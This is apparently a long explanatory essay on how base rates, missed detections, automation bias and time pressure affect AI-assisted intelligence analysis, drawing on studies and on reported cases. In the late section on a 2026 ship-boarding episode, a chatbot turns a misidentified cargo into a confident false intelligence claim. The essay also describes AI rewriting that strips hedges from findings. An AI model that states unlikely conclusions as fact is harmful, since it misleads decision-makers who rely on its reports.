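A second model that uses the same phone records will usually fail this condition. A reporter whose calls and journeys resemble a courier's will look like a courier in both models. Suppose the second model repeats 80% of the first model's false alarms and confirms 87 of the 90 targets. The list of people flagged by both models still contains 7,999 harmless people, and precision rises only to 1.1%. An analyst may take the models' agreement as corroboration, although it mostly reflects the same evidence counted twice.

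The follow-up steps in the second SKYNET presentation draw largely on the same kind of records as the original score, so they are a weak check on it. Analysts were to look for common meeting places, search for other phones at those places, compare contacts and check whether people shared handsets. Even Zaidan's place on the watch list may not have been independent evidence, because his contacts with militants could have led to both the listing and the high score. Human reviewers who rely on the same source as a model can repeat its errors.

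Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a study of computer security, proposes policies based on waiting times as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is costly when hackers are rare, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. An intelligence service can use such a policy only if the target will still be there later, and further alarms from the same sensor may repeat the original mistake.

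### When the base rate changes

A score that is accurate in one setting can be badly wrong in another because the base rate differs. Suppose developers test a launcher detector on equal numbers of launchers and trucks, and its scores are perfectly calibrated on that test. A score of 0.92 then means odds of 11.5 to 1 that a vehicle is a launcher. If only one vehicle in 10,000 is a launcher in the field, the odds for the same score fall to 11.5 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.1%.

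In a crisis, the base rate may rise. The table shows results for the same screening of 1,000,000 people, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Targets per million | Targets found | False alarms | Total alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 10,009 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 | 48% |

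When the number of targets rises from 10 to 1,000 per million, precision grows about ninetyfold, but the number of alarms grows by only 9%. Analysts who have learned in quiet times that nearly every alarm is false may therefore see little sign that an alarm is now more likely to be correct.

The best threshold changes too. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the base rate and the costs of errors affect the best decision rule only through a single ratio:

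(share of targets × cost of a miss) / (share of harmless cases × cost of a false alarm)

When targets are rare, a tenfold increase in their number lowers the best cut-off on the model's score by almost as much as a tenfold increase in the harm from missing one. A service that keeps its peacetime cut-off after either increase will fail to examine people it should.

Updating the base rate during a crisis is risky when the response is a strike, because the new rate is usually a guess. Suppose a calibrated model gives someone a 70% probability of being a target when one person in 10,000 is a target. If the service raises the assumed rate to one in 1,000, the odds rise about tenfold and the probability becomes 96%. This exceeds the 95% threshold for a strike, although nobody has learned anything new about him. If the true rate is still one in 10,000, his probability is still 70%, which is below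 the threshold.

A crisis can also raise the false-positive rate. Harmless people may flee, travel at unusual hours or change phones, making them look more like couriers than they did in the training data. If the base rate and the false-positive rate both rise tenfold and detection stays at 90%, the model flags 900 targets and 99,900 harmless people. Precision falls back to 0.9%, and analysts have ten times as many alarms to check.

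## Why missed threats are hard to see and to count

Someone who follows up an alert can discover that it was a false positive, but a false negative produces no alert to follow up. In the earlier example of a million screened people, a service that investigated all 10,089 flagged people would find 90 real targets and learn that the model's precision was 0.9%. The ten targets that the model missed are among the other 989,911 people, whom nobody has a reason to investigate. The service can therefore measure the model's precision during normal work, but not its detection rate.

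This can lead managers to make a system worse without noticing. Suppose complaints about false alarms persuade them to raise the threshold from medium to high in the bell-curve example. False alarms fall by 90% and precision rises, so every figure the managers can see improves. The number of missed targets triples, but their reports won't include that number. If developers then retrain the model on targets found through its alerts, the new data will mostly contain the kinds of target it could already find.

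### Where threats get lost

A threat can be missed at several points between collection and decision, and some of these misses leave a trace that a later investigator could find.

| How the threat is lost | What the analyst sees | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| Its score is below the threshold | No alert | The score, if the system stores scores for unflagged cases |
| It is too far down a ranked list | The top of the list | Its place in the list |
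| A summary omits it | A summary that looks complete | The source report |
| The model abstains | No alert | A log of unclassified cases |
| The analyst ignores the alert | One alert among many | The unopened or dismissed alert |

When analysts work through a ranked list, whether they miss a report depends on the deadline as well as on the model. Four analysts who need two minutes per report can read 600 reports in five hours, so they will reach the one in 500th place. If 300 new reports arrive and half of them score higher, that report drops to 650th place and nobody reads it in time, although its score has not changed.

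A model's abstention is useful only if people can tell it apart from a negative result. Suppose a model screens 1,000 intercepted calls, flags 20, clears 900 and declines to classify 80 because the sound is too poor. A display that shows only "20 alerts" makes the 80 look as safe as the 900. The 80 may be more dangerous, for example if units in the field use worse radios than headquarters staff.

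### People also miss rare targets

A human reviewer can miss a threat in plain view, and psychologists have found that people miss targets more often when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

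In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the comparison with 20 young adults, who each searched 1,400 displays for a tool among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Ten of them could not change their answers. They missed 10% of tools when 50% of displays contained one, 19% when 10% did, and 31% when 2% did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Many of the misses were therefore slips that people recognised just after answering "absent". Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity would matter much in slower work such as radiology, where a reader may spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

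A later study suggests that radiologists do miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms they read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one session, knowing it was an experiment, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six. The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers, which weakens the comparison, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed patients were waiting for results.

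Rarity mainly changes how much evidence people demand before they answer "present". Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was higher by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. This higher threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more misses, as it would if managers raised a model's threshold.

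The size of this shift in intelligence work is uncertain. It was larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right, which analysts seldom learn. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished. But the shift could also be larger in intelligence work than in most of the experiments, which used targets that appeared in 2 to 5% of displays, because many threats are much rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The game measured how rare each type of item was, so an analyst who often sees real threats may still overlook a kind of attack that she has almost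 never seen.

A model's alerts can recreate these conditions for the people who check them. In the screening of a million people, 0.9% of the alerts are real, close to the 1% in the first experiment. If the reviewers also missed 30% of real cases, they would dismiss 27 of the 90 targets that the model had found. Together with the ten that the model missed, the service would lose 37 of the 100 targets, even though the model detected 90 of them. Checking an alert differs from glancing at a picture, so the 30% miss rate may not apply to reviewers, and the example only illustrates how the two kinds of miss add up.

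### False alarms and later responses

Reviewers may also stop responding to alerts, which hospital researchers call alarm fatigue. Much of the evidence comes from intensive care, where monitors sound constantly. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* classed 61.1% of nurses' responses to alarms as ineffective, because the nurses silenced, ignored or switched off the alarm without finding its cause, or responded late. After the nurses received the manual, the share was still 53.1%. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one nurse described a colleague who had her back to a patient when his blood pressure suddenly dropped. Nobody noticed in time because someone had silenced the alarm.

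These findings show that staff often fail to respond, but not how much earlier false alarms contribute to this. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, a survey, offers closer evidence. Nurses' average fatigue score was 27.6 where fewer than 30% of alarms needed no action, and 35.4 where more than 70% needed none. But the nurses rated their own fatigue, and the survey did not measure whether the more tired ones missed more emergencies. Busy wards may also produce both more needless alarms and more tired nurses.

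Analysts have an incentive to ignore alerts even when they aren't fatigued. If 99% of alerts are false, an analyst who dismisses them all is right 99 times out of 100 and saves hours of work. The time lost to investigating false alerts is visible right away, but the consequences of dismissing the real one may not appear for months.

### Estimating misses from a sample

A service can estimate how many threats it missed by having people read a random sample of what the model discarded. Lawyers use this method when software sorts documents for a lawsuit. They call the share of relevant documents in the unread pile *elusion*, as *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains. The detection rate then follows:

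detection rate = found / (found + elusion × discarded)

Suppose a model has found 500 relevant reports and discarded 1,000,000. If 3 of 3,000 randomly chosen discarded reports turn out to be relevant, elusion (the share of discarded reports that are relevant) is about 0.1%. The model would then have missed about 1,000 relevant reports, so its detection rate was only about 500/1,500, or 33%.

If the sample contains no relevant reports, the formula gives 100%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that small samples can create a "misleading impression of perfect recall", recall being another name for the detection rate. The sample may simply have missed the relevant reports. If a share p of the pile is relevant, the chance that n randomly chosen reports include none is

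(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The chance of an empty sample falls to 5% when np is about 3, so at 95% confidence, the highest share of missed reports compatible with that result is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a sample of 3,000 reports, the limit is 0.1%, or about 1,000 missed reports in the pile of 1,000,000. The true detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

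Lawyers have often used samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 1,000,000 discarded reports, that margin is 20,000 reports. Even if the sample contained no relevant reports, the rule of three would allow about 1,250 misses. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of grossly exaggerating how accurately such samples can measure the detection rate.

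Larger samples quickly become impractical. At two minutes per report, reading 3,000 takes 100 hours. To lower the limit from 1,000 missed reports to 10, analysts would have to read about 260,000 and find no missed reports, which would take one person nearly 1,100 eight-hour days. To have a 95% chance of catching a single missed report, they would have to read 950,000.

In a crisis, even the 100 hours would have to come from the people who check alerts and write assessments. A sample from last week's pile may also show little about this week's if the enemy has since changed codes or begun to move. It is also not always clear which reports are relevant. An order for fuel may look routine until someone connects it to a satellite photograph taken two days later. Finally, the people who read the sample may miss relevant reports themselves, because such reports are rare. If they overlook 30% of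 them, the limit rises from about 1,000 to about 1,400.

Sampling only the reports that scored just below the threshold takes less work. If there are 20,000 of them and a random sample of 3,000 contains nothing relevant, the 20,000 probably include at most about 20 misses. This estimate does not cover the other 980,000 reports, where a threat unlike anything in the training data may well fall.

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) takes another approach, which worked well in simulations. Chao's estimator uses how often the same items turn up to estimate how many remain unseen, as the birdwatcher can do with species. If several searches of one pile keep finding the same relevant reports, few others probably remain. But searches that all miss the same kinds of report will also keep finding the same ones, and the estimate will then be too low.

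A service could also insert known cases into its analysts' workload, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. If the analysts miss 20 of 100 inserted reports, their detection rate for such reports is about 80%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), many countries require a similar system for airport screening, which adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags. In the paper's experiments, people who searched for two rare letters got better at finding the one that appeared more often in the inserted tests, but improved little at finding the other. Analysts could therefore score well on familiar test cases and still often miss something new. In a live crisis, someone might also act on an invented warning before learning that it was a test.

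Doctors can count some missed tumours later, because a tumour that a scan missed may cause symptoms before the next scan. These "interval cancers" make up about 15 to 40% of the cancers detected in a screened population, according to *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations. An intelligence service learns of a missed plot if it ends in an attack, but it may never learn of one that the plotters abandoned.

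### The warnings before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza and killed more than 1,200 people. The published inquiries into the failure to foresee the attack come mainly from the organisations that failed. *Investigation highlights Israeli intelligence failures in lead-up to Hamas' October 7 attack* (Izso and Tawfeeq) describes a 19-page report that the military released in February 2025. The military concluded its inquiries in October 2026. Helm (2026) reported in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry three years after the attack.

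Israel had collected the information it needed to take the threat seriously. Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, knew as early as 2018 that Hamas had a plan to invade but did not consider it realistic, according to Michigan Public's report on the agency's own inquiry (2025). TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'* reports that a committee of experts appointed by the army's chief of staff found that military units had held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence", and that the army had not raised its readiness despite the warning. A warrant officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had warned that Hamas was ready for a large surprise assault, and the army honoured the officer for this in October 2026, according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026).

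The inquiries mostly blame assumptions. The military found that commanders saw no urgent threat from Gaza and concentrated on other fronts, such as Hezbollah in Lebanon (Dawn, 2025). The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, also attributes the surprise to leaders who moved intelligence resources away from Gaza and did not heed analysts' warnings.

The odds rule shows how a wrong assumption can lead an officer to dismiss good intelligence. In an invented example, an officer puts the odds of an invasion at 1 to 9,999. He then receives a report that multiplies the odds by 90, but he still considers an invasion less than 1% likely. If he had started at 1 to 99, the same report would have brought him to about 48%. A more sensitive model would have sent another warning to people who already discounted such warnings, without correcting their starting odds.

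The military also found "overreliance on technological surveillance", according to the Center for Israel Education (2025). Major General Roni Numa gave an example in July 2026. He leads an inquiry into the army's handling of "Jericho Wall", a document containing Hamas's invasion plan. He said some people in the units had believed that speech-to-text software could replace listeners who understood Arabic and its cultural context, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026).

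Numa's remark concerns a belief about staffing. He did not claim that the software had mistranscribed or discarded a warning, and none of these accounts identifies a model that scored the invasion plan low or left it out of a summary. The documented failure is that people received warnings and did not believe them. Software may have lost other warnings, and such losses are hard to find afterwards.

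## What time pressure does to models and to the people who check them

A deadline can make a model's answer worse before any analyst sees it. A language model writes one token (a chunk of text) at a time, and a reasoning model's intermediate steps may be much longer than its answer. Someone who needs answers sooner can choose a smaller model, which does less calculation per token. They can also limit the model's reasoning or the number of times it searches the source documents.

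### Less computation per answer

Switching reasoning off can greatly reduce a model's accuracy, though the loss varies widely between models. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) tested 13 models on ten sets of multiple-choice questions covering subjects from medicine to industrial sensors. Reasoning raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 by 12.7 percentage points but that of Claude Sonnet 4 by only 2.1. Raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added only 0.5 to 2.1 points. The models used 7 to 20% of the higher limit, or roughly 600 to 1,600 tokens. Generating these takes 6 to 16 seconds at an assumed 100 tokens a second, so a deadline of a few minutes doesn't justify switching reasoning off for a single question.

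Volume is harder to deal with. If a model spent ten seconds reasoning about each of the 6 million pages that Maven handles in a day, about 700 copies would have to run around the clock. A service with limited hardware may therefore have to reserve reasoning for some of the material.

Choosing a smaller model may reduce accuracy less than one would expect. In the ReasonLab tests, size did not predict accuracy among models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). But these models came from different companies and generations, so the small version of a particular model may still be less accurate than the large one.

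A model can do worse when its reasoning is cut short than when it doesn't reason at all. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives one model's accuracy on questions about images under different limits on its reasoning.

| Reasoning limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 68.9% |
| 1,024 tokens | 61.6% |
| About 2,000 tokens | 67.7% |
| About 4,000 tokens | 72.3% |
| About 8,000 tokens | 75.2% |
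| About 16,000 tokens | 76.0% |

With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model did 7 points worse than when it answered directly. A likely reason is that it had to answer before it finished reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives this explanation for the low accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 models under very small limits. An operator with a hard deadline may therefore get better answers by turning reasoning off than by interrupting it.

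The same paper found that longer reasoning adds little when a question depends on knowing a fact. Reasoning cannot supply an arbitrary fact that the model never learned. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5% on one set of questions when reasoning effort rose from low to medium, and nothing more at high effort.

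Reasoning can help more when the answer is in the documents supplied. *TimeStampEval* (2025) tested whether a model could locate passages in transcripts, which is close to an analyst's work. Reasoning raised accuracy from 37% to as much as 77% with a poorly arranged prompt, and from 89% to 96% with a well-arranged one. The well-arranged prompt was more accurate without reasoning than the poorly arranged one was with it, so an analyst in a hurry may gain more from a tested template than from waiting for the model to reason.

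Some studies have found that too much reasoning lowers accuracy. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), researchers made models continue by adding the word "Wait" each time they were about to stop. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and this happened earlier on easier problems. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) used the same method on three sets of mathematics problems and also found that accuracy fell. These results are weak evidence about ordinary use, since models often stop much sooner when they aren't forced to continue. In the transcript test, the model typically used 600 to 850 tokens even when its limit was 20,000.

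Fewer searches could matter more than shorter reasoning. Suppose each search has a 60% chance of finding the one report that contradicts the others. With three independent searches, the chance of missing that report is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. With time for only one search, it is 40%. In practice the difference would be smaller, because similar searches tend to miss the same reports. The model could still write a fluent answer after a single search, and a reader would not see how many searches it had made.

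### Following the machine and overlooking what it missed

Automation bias makes people less likely to catch a model's errors, and psychologists distinguish two forms of it. A person makes a *commission error* by following a wrong output without checking it against other evidence, or despite evidence that contradicts it. For example, an analyst might approve a strike on a harvester that the detector labelled a launcher. A person makes an *omission error* by overlooking a problem that the machine did not report, as when an analyst never opens the photograph of a real launcher because the detector drew no box on it. An omission error is the person's mistake, though an omission in a model's summary can cause it.

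*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that she, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick, watch four gauges, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

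Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and only one student followed none. The students with the aid made these errors even though they guessed that it was right only about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Telling analysts that a model makes mistakes may therefore not be enough to make them check it.

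The aid was still useful overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the advantage would disappear if the aid failed on about 20 events in 100. This is a rough estimate, because people would probably follow a less reliable aid less often.

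Professionals make the same errors. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire to airline pilots. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire. Afterwards they wrote that the message alone would not have justified shutting it down. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also remembered signs that had not been there, so a reviewer's claim to have checked something is weak evidence that she did.

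An analyst can check a model's output and still miss an error. Laboratory experiments on automated aids suggest that people who follow a wrong output may have skipped part of the cross-check, seen the contradicting information but discounted it, or looked straight at it without taking it in. A computer log can record that an analyst opened a photograph, but not whether she took in what it showed.

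Adding a second person may not reduce errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made omission and commission errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. One plausible reason is that a trained person can learn to question an alert, but gets no reminder to look when there is no alert.

### Identifying aircraft within ten seconds

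These flight experiments date from the 1990s and tested simple warning systems. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. Most then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

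About 20% of the people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after advice from the algorithm. The share peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little familiarity makes people rely on AI too much. But changing an answer could also correct a mistake, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

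People changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This is only weak evidence about time pressure, because those rounds had less time and a better-hidden aircraft, and always came after the easier ones.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education who did the same task in the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of cases, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the paper estimates rates of 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and familiarity with AI.

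The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases, which would make distrust of algorithms far more common than excessive trust. That conclusion is doubtful because the 45% appears to include people who already had the right answer and kept it. The number of cases is about the same as the total number of easy rounds with advice from the algorithm.

The lower rate of wrong switches among cadets is more convincing and suggests that military education may help. But the cadets took part three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar, and the experiment could not measure omission errors. Its algorithm was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Officers might therefore check a good model less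 carefully than the cadets checked this one.

### Experiments that vary the time available

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) isolated the effect of time pressure by changing the time available and keeping the task the same. Operators of a simulated drone searched for targets with an automated aid. Those with less time depended more on the aid, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

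Relying more on a machine when time is short can therefore be sensible. Suppose an analyst working alone judges 90% of images correctly when she has five minutes for each, but only 70% when she has ten seconds. A model judges 80% correctly. If she must choose between her own judgement and the model's, she should trust herself when she has five minutes and the model when she has ten seconds. But if snow has cut the model's accuracy to 50% and she does not know it, following the model will make her wrong more often than relying on her own judgement would, even when she has only ten seconds.

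*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes related work by Rice and Keller in which operators with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and did at least as well as it did. The follow-up found that time pressure brought less benefit when targets were easy to find.

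Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) found in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* that time pressure made people more likely to miss dangerous items, even when they had an automated aid. Hurried participants also inspected less of the image when a bag contained no target.

In two similar experiments, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray. The shorter time lowered performance both with and without an aid when the aid gave its advice before the person had inspected the image. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter time harmed only the people who had no aid. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

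The order of advice and judgement mattered in another setting too. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 316 people solved logic puzzles by choosing medicines for sick aliens. Some saw the AI's recommendation first, and others had to answer before they saw it. People under time pressure overrelied on the AI more when its recommendation came first than in the other conditions, but people without time pressure showed no such difference.

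One explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency to start from the first answer seen and adjust it. Adjusting takes time and effort, so someone in a hurry may stop too early. An analyst who reads a model's draft before the underlying reports is in the same position as the participants who saw the recommendation first.

In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks of five minutes, with mixed results. The first timed block changed how they worked, but their behaviour stayed much the same when the timer disappeared. If analysts react the same way, habits formed during a crisis could last into quieter weeks.

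Swaroop and colleagues cite research by Cao and others in which time pressure increased or decreased reliance on AI, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, a study of planning missile strikes, people used the automation significantly more often under pressure but did not significantly change their strategy for solving the problem. More frequent use of a tool therefore does not prove that people have stopped thinking for themselves.

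### Checking a language model's text

Checking a paragraph takes more work than glancing at a gauge, because the reviewer has to find the sources and compare the wording. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted wrong answers that were well written. Fluent language and plausible-looking citations hid many of the errors. The study did not vary the time available. It also changed the rating forms between rounds, so the denser tasks may not be the only cause of this change.

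Debora Pfaff, an associate professor at the National Intelligence University, made a similar argument about intelligence analysts in June 2026. She wrote that an analyst under time pressure or with a heavy workload may accept AI-generated content uncritically. The analyst's role then shifts from making sense of the evidence to judging a machine's account. Pfaff thinks the influence starts earlier, when a model helps to frame the question and suggests explanations. For example, an analyst might carefully test a model's three explanations for a convoy and never consider a fourth.

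Pfaff argues this but does not report how often analysts accept false text or how much a heavier workload raises that rate. Swaroop's second experiment gives her some support by showing that people under pressure can rely too heavily on advice they see first. But its participants were solving puzzles, and the West Point study, which its researchers call the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population, used pictures of aircraft. Neither study tested trained analysts who had to check a language model's report against its sources before a deadline.

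### What two analysts can check in an hour

Even analysts with no automation bias cannot catch errors in items they have no time to open. Suppose a model flags 400 items, 32 (8%) of which are wrong. Two analysts have an hour each, and a proper check takes six minutes per item, so they can check 20 items, or 5% of the total. If they choose the items at random, their sample will contain 1.6 errors on average. If they catch 90% of the errors in their sample, they will find an average of 1.4 and miss more than 30. There is a 22% chance that they will find none.

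The next table shows how much different changes would help.

| Situation | Items checked | Share of errors caught in checked items | Errors found, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 90% | 1.4 |
| Analysts never miss an error | 20 | 100% | 1.6 |
| Analysts follow wrong outputs as often as Skitka's students | 20 | 35% | 0.6 |
| Four analysts instead of two | 40 | 90% | 2.9 |
| Two analysts glance at every item | 400 | 10% (assumed) | 3.2 |

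In this example, doubling the number of analysts would help much more than making them perfect. Automation bias would still cut the number of errors found by more than half. Checking all 400 items properly would take 40 hours of work.

In the last row, the analysts spread their two hours over all 400 items, at 18 seconds each. These glances find more errors than 20 full checks if they catch more than 4.5% of all the errors. A glance may be enough to spot an impossible date or a tree labelled as a tank, but not a fluent summary that misstates a source the analyst has no time to open. Hurried analysts may also reject correct items. If they dismissed 5% of the 368 correct items, they would lose about 18 real threats or facts to remove three errors.

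A slightly better model could remove more errors than the analysts do. Reducing the share of wrong items from 8% to 7% would remove four errors, nearly three times as many as the two analysts find with full checks. In multiple-choice tests by Preet and colleagues, a larger reasoning limit raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points, though these gains may not carry over to intelligence reports. Ten more seconds of reasoning on each of the 400 items would take one copy of the model 67 minutes, but 100 copies sharing the work would take only 40 seconds. With enough hardware, cutting the model's reasoning to meet the deadline would save very little time compared with the 40 hours needed to check its output.

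## How a false claim passed from a chatbot to a military operation

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report claimed it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

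### From the manifest to the aircraft

Ynetnews and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* retell CNN's report in detail. In their accounts, the claim passed through six steps.

1. Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about this intelligence.
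3. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence from government databases and concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components.
4. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard form of an intelligence report, and sent it out.
5. The report circulated through the military. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
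6. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

The military then called off the operation, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times.

The Indian Express reports instead that the analyst fed the signals intelligence to the chatbot and that more experienced analysts caught the mistake. The first difference affects how easily the analyst could have noticed the error. If the chatbot searched the databases itself, the analyst may never have seen the intercepts behind its answer, whereas pasting them in would at least have put them on her screen.

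One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war", but launching aircraft does not prove that anyone had decided to board the ship. Because a ship keeps moving, a commander can reasonably launch aircraft while the checks continue and recall them if necessary. The late check may therefore have been a normal part of the preparations, but the published accounts also fit the possibility that it happened only because somebody had doubts. In that case, the military was lucky, and a similar report could get through next time.

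### What is still unknown

CNN's account is based on unnamed sources, four of whom described the preparations. None of the retellings names the ship or gives a more exact date than spring. CNN could not establish what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The New Republic adds that the chatbot may or may not have been GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that it is also unclear whether the analyst knew about the mistake before the report circulated, and what checks the report went through.

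The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP. In a later statement to the Daily Beast, published in *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a Defense Department official declined to comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations but said that the department was committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The statement neither confirms nor denies the episode, and this general commitment is not evidence that anyone verified the report before it went out.

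It is also unknown what mistake the chatbot made. It may have invented the components. It may instead have connected unrelated items, such as an ordinary entry in the manifest and an intercepted call about a different shipment. Or it may have misread an ambiguous entry such as "vacuum pumps", which both food packers and uranium enrichment plants use. A human analyst could also have made the last two mistakes, so the report might have been wrong even without AI.

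The wording of the analyst's question could have contributed to the false claim. The United States had vowed to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, so an analyst might well have asked whether the cargo could serve a nuclear program. In Allen and Peterson's experiment with hospital prices, stating the desired conclusion shifted the models' estimates towards it. Nobody has published the analyst's wording, so this is a guess.

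### Doubts that disappear at hand-offs

At each hand-off, the next reader receives a sentence, usually without the reasoning behind it. Suppose an analyst draws three conclusions about a ship.

- The pumps on the manifest are probably of the type used for enrichment (70%).
- If so, the buyer is probably a front company (70%).
- If both are true, the company is probably buying for a weapons program (70%).

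On the scale in Directive 203, each of these steps is "likely". The chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, which is "unlikely" on the same scale. A model that summarises the argument as "the ship is carrying components for a weapons program" presents an unlikely conclusion as fact. A summary that called the conclusion "likely" would also be wrong, because that word applies only to the individual steps.

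The analyst's second use of AI could have caused such a loss, because a model has to rewrite a finding to put it into standard form, and Belem and colleagues found that rewriting tends to raise certainty. In their radiology test, the first paraphrase raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences, and the total reached 40% after five paraphrases. It would have reached 67% if each paraphrase had affected 20% of the remaining sentences. Later rewrites therefore had less effect than the first, which suggests that some sentences lose their hedges easily and others hardly at all.

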